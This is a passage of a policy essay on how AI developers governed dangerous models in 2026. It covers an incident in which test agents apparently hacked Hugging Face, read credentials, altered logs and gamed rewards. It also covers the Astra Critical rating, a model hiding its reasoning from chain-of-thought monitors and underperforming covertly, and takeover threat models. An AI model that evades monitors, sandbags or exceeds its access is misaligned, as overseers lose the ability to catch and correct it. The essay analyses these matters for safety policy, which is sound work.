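The breach also shows that rules applying only at release miss harm done earlier. Such a rule could have kept GPT-5.6 Sol from the public, but it would never have applied to the research model, which had no planned release. To prevent the breach, a rule would have had to set conditions for training or testing.

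### Theft, insiders and AI-run research

A model can also do harm before release if someone steals it. A stolen copy is as hard to control as an open-weight model, and defenders may not know that it is circulating. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A human intruder who found the same flaws might have got as far. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and promised to control access to weights in general more tightly.

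An employee with permission to use a "helpful-only" model could ask it to help plan an attack, without having to steal anything. Keeping the model from the public doesn't prevent this, since the employee already has access. A developer can limit the danger by giving fewer people access and checking their requests, though both measures slow down research.

AI systems that do AI research could cause harm more slowly. A model that writes training code, launches experiments and grades its successors could pass its flaws on to them, or weaken the tests meant to catch those flaws. OpenAI's investigation found milder versions of both problems. In a training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating became more common and sometimes earned rewards, which may have taught the model to cheat. The agents' altered logs would also have misled anyone who relied on them.

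Models can affect each other unintentionally. On 19 July, in a separate test, a model from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If AI-run research introduced a flaw that surfaced only after a later model reached customers, people would probably count it as a risk of release, even though it began in development.

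### Would release have been worse?

Defenders of building first can reply that the harm was small. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. They can also argue that the testing worked, because it revealed dangerous behaviour while the research model was still inside the company. If OpenAI had released the same models with no safeguards, many more people could have run them, including people who wanted to carry out attacks.

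That last comparison is correct, but OpenAI doesn't release its models without safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Each run of the test version therefore carried a higher risk of unrequested hacking than a run of the public version would have. Release could still create more total risk, because customers run a model far more often and some of them intend harm.

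Testing was also only partly responsible for exposing the problem. The test showed what the models would do, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she was surprised the companies had not been monitoring their models in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

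Testers have to reduce a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but they can monitor it more closely without affecting the measurement, as long as the monitor only watches. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for the investigation. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the alert in June.

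OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger measure, in which a classifier blocks an attempt to escape a test before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new requirement is a conditional prohibition on development, since it forbids some training and testing until a safeguard is in place. The breach supports rules of this kind more clearly than a ban on building such models, because OpenAI could have run a similar test with much better protection.

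### What the incidents can show about catastrophe

The breach showed that AI models would carry out such an attack without anyone directing them to, and that a leading developer could miss the signs for weeks. It revealed little new about what the models could do. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models were capable of such an attack.

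It is less clear how far this behaviour would carry over to other settings. The models had been told to hack something, and Anthropic considers its own models unlikely to misbehave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. Its models kept to the exercises they were given, did not coordinate and did not hide what they had done. But Anthropic found that confusion about whether the exercise was real could not fully explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation.

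Some of OpenAI's agents went further and stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. One agent did not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation. Hundreds of copies were running, so the attack went ahead even though some refused. A model that behaves well in most runs can therefore still be dangerous when a company runs many copies that can communicate.

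The agents were trying to pass a test, and these incidents are not evidence that they wanted to cause a disaster. The damage might have been far worse if they had broken into a hospital or a power company in pursuit of a score, but they could enter such a system without being able to disable it, and well-defended targets may be harder to enter. The incidents are even weaker evidence about biological weapons, since a model that escapes onto the internet would still need people or laboratories to make anything physical.

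The absence of a catastrophe so far is not strong evidence of safety either. In the invented example, building stopped being worthwhile once d passed about 0.4%. If each model had a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, developers would have to build about 750 models before the probability of seeing no catastrophe fell to about 5%. They have built far fewer frontier models than that. The risks are also not fully independent, as the shared contractor shows, and the safety record of older, weaker models is becoming less informative about the models now in training.

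## GPT-6 Astra: a model rated Critical, paused and then released

Unlike Meta with Muse Spark, OpenAI had to apply its rule for Critical models. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It paused part of its work, added safeguards, and released the model on 3 September.

### What OpenAI had promised

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) scored a model's risk before and after safeguards, on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only models with a "post-mitigation score of 'high' or below". Development of a model that was critical before safeguards could therefore continue if safeguards lowered its score to high or below. OpenAI exempted work that made a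 model safer, and described a pause in development or deployment as a last resort. It also wanted dependable evidence that a critical model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced these scores with capability thresholds. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a model needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A Critical model poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm. It needs safeguards during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". For Critical cyber abilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security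 controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

Taken literally, this halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard, even if OpenAI hasn't met it. Other clauses require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the 2025 version doesn't define "sufficiently". The 2023 test was more definite because the score after safeguards had to fall to a level OpenAI had described in advance.

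OpenAI had a better reason to restrict development than Meta did in 2025. It listed an attack on its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical cyber model, and such an attack could happen even if the model were never released.

### Benefits and the clause on rivals

Neither version has a test in which a model's benefits can outweigh its risks. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient based on the model's capabilities, the threats they create, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI mentions benefits as a reason for developing AI safely but does not list them among these factors.

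Benefits can still affect the decision. The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept "any residual risks". OpenAI sets no numerical limit on those risks, and whoever decides will probably consider the value of the release.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

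Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, they would still be stronger than the rival's. The company could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, because attackers would already be using the rival's model. If several companies reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it announced Astra's rating and release.

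In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. That version's security controls and example safeguards were written for High models. In mid-August 2026, when Astra already seemed likely to be Critical, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

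### From first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing all internal activities with Astra except those that met its stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

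On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Many other tasks involving Astra were also waiting for more secure computing environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to them first. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

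OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. It formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Reports of another pause in training emerged at the end of September.

It is hard to tell how much of the August pause came from the Critical rule. In August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on the day of the rating, dates the two-week pause from the breach and says its purpose was to harden the training infrastructure. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some advanced training over attacks by rogue agents, so a breach may be enough to prompt a pause without a Critical rating. The run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for future versions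 of Astra, so the hold did not necessarily delay the version that customers received. The clearest effect of the Critical rule was the narrower restriction of 7 August on work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

### Was Astra really Critical?

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. In 2023, the first test had covered flaws "across all software projects". OpenAI had since made the Critical rating easier to reach, but it had also made the required response less definite.

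OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from trials on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

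Other evidence was less clear. The testing firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited the lack of a successful attack to justify rating the model High, but it chose the more restrictive rating of Critical.

The system card also includes Irregular's results on longer attacks, which were clearer. Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, up 32 percentage points. Irregular ran its tests in isolated environments without public internet access, so the results don't show how well Astra would do against a live company network.

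### What the safeguards cost and achieved

OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the figure varied widely between tasks. The company also said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

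The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tests OpenAI published. Astra did better in the first three rows, while the last row shows a change that makes Astra harder to monitor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked decoy targets during hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
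| Controlled its written reasoning as instructed | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The comparison in the first row somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI's attacker models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra still failed on 8.5% of them. If an attacker made ten independent attempts with that chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Customers face further safeguards, including classifiers that can block an answer, and one successful prompt is usually far from enough to carry out a whole attack. Four outside firms tested Astra's protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added defences against them.

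For the decoy test, OpenAI used some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test set from the Hugging Face incident. It planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure, where a well-behaved model should not look. Astra never attacked the decoys and solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately. OpenAI cautioned that two decoy services gave only limited evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

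The system card also reports a less favourable result from Britain's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra simulated hacking challenges before the release in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project and creating fake identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. The whole exercise was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so it is unclear whether it would have done the same on the real internet. Still, the result is a reason not to rely much on OpenAI's similar test alone, in which Astra never touched a decoy.

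### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI relies partly on monitoring a model's written chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it can do more without writing any reasoning.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one example from the system card, OpenAI asked Astra a question about a historical figure and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't keep the question out of its reasoning.

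OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use this control to avoid detection. It instructed the model to attack a decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. Monitoring actions works less well when they look innocent. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

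Covert underperformance is a serious problem for a rule based on capability thresholds, because a model that hides its abilities could appear to be below Critical and never face the requirements for that level. This did not happen with Astra. OpenAI rated it Critical, and had to instruct it to hide its mistakes. But OpenAI would have less reason to trust a low score from a future model with the same skill.

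OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers good behaviour the main protection and monitoring a second layer, which is reasonable if the evidence of good behaviour is strong. But Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it used.

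### Access for defenders

Attackers and defenders need many of the same cyber abilities. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to build an attack to show that the flaw matters. OpenAI argued in August that models such as Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), extended this argument from access to training. He wrote that the need for defences against other AI was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He thought there was only a short time to secure critical systems with the best available models, but he warned against using the need for defences as an "excuse for recklessness".

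Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called the argument circular, since the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. That objection is strongest if OpenAI's own progress creates the threat or pushes rivals to move faster. If other developers would soon reach the same abilities anyway, the argument isn't circular, because a few months' head start would let defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. The head start is more useful the faster defenders can make repairs. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into because some systems might still be unpatched.

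The argument is stronger for building a model than for releasing it widely. In the browser and operating-system trials, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it found, then informed the software's maintainers. Defenders benefited from this work without a public release.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In tests of building sample attacks to confirm that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders therefore gain most from Daybreak Blue, and their needs do little to justify releasing the model more widely. The wider release has to be justified by Astra's ordinary uses and by how well its safeguards work. It may still help small organisations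 that never apply for special access, but the version they get is much less capable of confirming flaws in this way.

### Did the rule hold?

OpenAI can make a good case that it did. The company had published the threshold before Astra existed, gave its own model the more restrictive rating, and accepted delays and higher computing costs. Because the rule allowed development to resume with adequate safeguards, a halt of only a few weeks is not a failure in itself. In the opening section's invented example, building the system had a value of about −1 when the chance of a catastrophe during development was 0.5%, and about +3 when it was 0.1%. A pause that reduced the risk that much would be worthwhile if the delay lost less than about 4 in value.

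OpenAI's announcements gave no estimate of the risk before or after its pause, so outsiders can't make this calculation for Astra. They also can't compare the safeguards with a standard set in advance. *Path to Astra* said the safeguards had to prevent malicious use and quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model, but it gave no threshold for either. OpenAI worked out the requirements for a Critical model when it already had one it wanted to release.

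The "halt" was also only partial. OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale and continued work with Astra that met its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the leading companies had adopted the milder word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The 2025 wording allows work to continue if safeguards for it are already in place, but a reader who saw only the words "halt further development" would probably have expected a more complete stop.

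OpenAI, which had the most to gain from releasing Astra, also decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's advice. The board can reverse leadership's decision, but outside testers cannot. In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. In the 2025 version, it promises outside evaluation of capabilities only if it decides a model needs deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". For Astra, OpenAI did bring in several outside groups and published some of their unfavourable findings. But Britain's AI Security Institute had limited time and could not finish testing how easily Astra could be monitored when it worked as an agent.

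On this evidence, the threshold changed what OpenAI did but did not limit how much risk it could accept. The threshold contributed to the August restrictions and new safeguards, even if the breach was partly responsible for them. The decision to release depended on how to interpret "sufficiently", which OpenAI decided for itself after the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI may have been right that the remaining risk was small, but the same rule would have allowed less careful leaders to accept a larger one.

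Three days after the release, Pachocki called for policies like OpenAI's to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not specify that limit when it released Astra.

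## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6: models built but withheld from the public

In 2026, the public waited more than three months for a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had chosen to withhold. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at the American government's request. Both companies kept running their models internally in the meantime. OpenAI later released Astra less than four weeks after warning that the model might be Critical.

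### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour to make sure it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available, largely because of the model's skill at hacking.

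*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind that decision. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program's source code on a system isolated from the internet and asked it to find a security flaw. Over several weeks, it found thousands of serious flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

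Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had done this only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete attack the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for limiting access.

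Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the company could not easily have judged the danger before building the model. The option to build first and decide about release later is most useful in this situation.

Outsiders disagreed about how far ahead the model was. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, compared results on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing attacks. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. These findings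 could all be true if the smaller models were good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Outsiders could not examine all the flaws to settle the question, because more than 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely publish the details.

### Who got access, and why the public did not

Anthropic gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use the model only to find and fix security flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

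Anthropic explained that it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using the same skills that defenders need. It also expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to start repairs before then.

Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos. The company judged the catastrophic risks covered by the policy to be low, and thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with a general release. It restricted the model mainly to prevent a surge in cyberattacks. Because this caution went beyond the policy, no published condition determined when the restriction should end.

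### One model under two names

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

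A week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5 was for the Glasswing partners and had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic now called its safeguards robust enough for general release. It had been working on them for months, so the earlier statement may have been out of date, but the announcement gave test results but no standard that the safeguards had to meet.

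Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or "distillation", which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When one detects such a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of trying, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers first.

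This arrangement lets the public use most of the model's abilities while only selected groups get the dangerous ones. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, and OpenAI later limited Astra's cyber abilities in a similar way. The separation works less well when the same skill is both useful and dangerous. Anthropic wrote that its scientists had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, but Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

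Fable's first public release lasted three days. On 12 June the American government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak that had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair legal process. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access was back by 1 July.

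### The two-week restriction on GPT-5.6

The government took a milder approach with OpenAI. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) traces the request to concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity policy and for science and technology policy. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

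On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this process becoming normal practice, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI also said Sol, the most powerful version, was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two browsers, Sol had found flaws and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete attack by itself.

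The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release a model. A presidential order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, but OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

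GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, which happened two days after the model's public launch. The attack started in OpenAI's own testing, so limiting the number of customers could not have prevented it.

### Why release may need stricter rules

Releasing a model gives many more people access to it. Suppose one person in a million is willing and able to use a model for a serious attack. A company with 1,000 employees has about a 0.1% chance of employing such a person, while 100 million customers would include about 100 of them. If each of them tried once and safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, at least one would still be likely to succeed.

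A company can also choose and supervise its staff more closely than its customers, some of whom will be hostile. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that testing before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption, as it does for many ordinary products. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model on similar grounds, arguing that open access would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software. The post contrasts that decision with the one on GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI delayed out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless.

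Releasing a model can also mean losing control over copies of it. This risk is greatest with open weights, but it exists with hosted models too. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but it could not switch off a model that a competitor had already trained on Fable's answers, and that model could lack safeguards.

Delaying release gives defenders time to prepare. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but today they mostly help defenders. The researchers expect the same of AI in the long run, with a dangerous period before defenders catch up.

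The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly people fix the flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Attackers could still exploit any flaw that a partner found but nobody repaired in that time.

Limiting access also leaves out many defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners after the June expansion. Schneier on Security warned that one company will inevitably miss flaws, and that people who had no say will be harmed when those flaws are in a hospital or a power grid. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few companies and divert money from securing infrastructure.

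### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from late June 2026, makes a broader objection. Its author is mainly concerned about a takeover, either by an AI with goals no human shares or by one that serves a single person or a small group.

The argument starts with a company using an AI internally to do AI research. That AI builds a more capable successor, which the company eventually releases. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it takes over at that point. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

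The author thinks people need to intervene when the company starts relying on AI to do its research, rather than concentrate on checking each model before release. By the time of those checks, the AI that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. A model capable of taking over might also be able to pass safety tests by pretending to be harmless, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to keep it from the public. Competition would push the company to release such a useful system, and the system could also escape or be stolen.

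Delaying release does not slow that research. If the company keeps developing and using its models, the delay only widens the gap between its AI and what everyone else can use, giving the company, and perhaps a few officials, more relative power. The public has less chance to see what AI can do and react to it, and outside researchers cannot use the best models to study AI safety or improve public decision-making. Giving access to selected partners helps a little, but the author thinks it loses most of the benefits of a public release.

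The author tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. On this view, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The author also thinks companies should release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. Under many assumptions, Bostrom (2026) favours almost the reverse order, in which developers move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before full deployment.

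The gap depends on both the pace of progress and the length of the delay. Suppose a company makes a major advance every eight months. A four-month delay leaves the public half an advance behind, but if AI-run research doubles the pace, the same delay leaves the public a whole advance behind. The argument will therefore matter more if AI speeds up AI research.

The objection also changes the formula in the opening section, which gave a withheld model a value of zero. If the gap is harmful, a withheld model has a negative value. In the invented example, releasing a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe was worth −40, so withholding it would still be right unless the harm from the gap exceeded 40. With a 1.2% chance, release would be worth −2, and a harm of 3 from the gap would be enough to justify release. The objection therefore matters most when the decision is close. It also makes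 building less attractive, because shelving a dangerous model would now do some harm. Building was worth about +3 in the original example, and a harm of about 6 from the gap would reduce that to zero.

### How far the objection goes

One reader replied that the post's real implication was to delay development and internal use. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made a similar proposal in July, calling for research to slow enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But a company that cannot persuade its rivals to slow down still has to decide what to do with a finished model, and the post's author would usually release it.

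Another reader thought a takeover was much more likely to come from models in internal use than from released ones. If so, internal use is even more dangerous than the post suggests. Early release also becomes a weaker remedy, because it might help outsiders notice the danger but would not stop a model already acting inside the company.

Outsiders can also learn about a model without getting access to it. Anthropic published a long report on Mythos Preview and let government testers examine the model. This partly addresses the worry about secrecy, though outsiders still disagreed about how exceptional the model was, and most of the evidence remained confidential. Fable does more to address that worry, because the public could try nearly the full model on most tasks.

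The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it would speed up AI research. Other companies could use a released model in their research or copy its abilities through distillation, which would bring dangerous systems closer and reduce the leading company's head start. Safeguards could block some of this, but they might also hinder independent safety researchers, whose work is one of the author's reasons for wanting early release.

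The author acknowledges that a delay may also be a first step towards restricting development. The June order against Anthropic was a partial step in that direction because it covered foreign employees, so it may have slowed internal use as well as release.

The two sides disagree less once the risks are separated, as in this table.

| Risk | Effect of delaying release while internal use continues |
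|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by outsiders | Reduces the risk while defenders use the time to fix flaws |
| Biological attacks by outsiders | Reduces the risk in the short term, though refusals may achieve much of this without a delay |
| Theft, or misuse by employees | Does little |
| AI takeover through automated research | Does not address the cause, and makes it harder for outsiders to notice |
| Concentration of power | Increases the risk |

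*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably helps against misuse in the near term. The author is unsure about the following years and suspects that delay does harm in the long run, because society learns from gradual releases and a sudden jump in publicly available AI abilities could catch it unprepared. The author also thinks biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving defenders of much.

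The case for delay is therefore quite strong for Mythos Preview. The main danger was cyberattacks, defenders could use the time to repair software, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted. The case is weaker for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had rated below Critical and was releasing with safeguards, though two weeks was a short time to wait for further testing. Neither delay addressed the dangers of internal use. In September, when Anthropic released the next versions of Fable and Mythos, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", citing uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

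The post suggests that if a model would be unacceptably dangerous in both internal and public use, even training it may be too risky, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

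## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards were too weak to keep them safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one company paused while its competitors carried on.

### The promise of 2023

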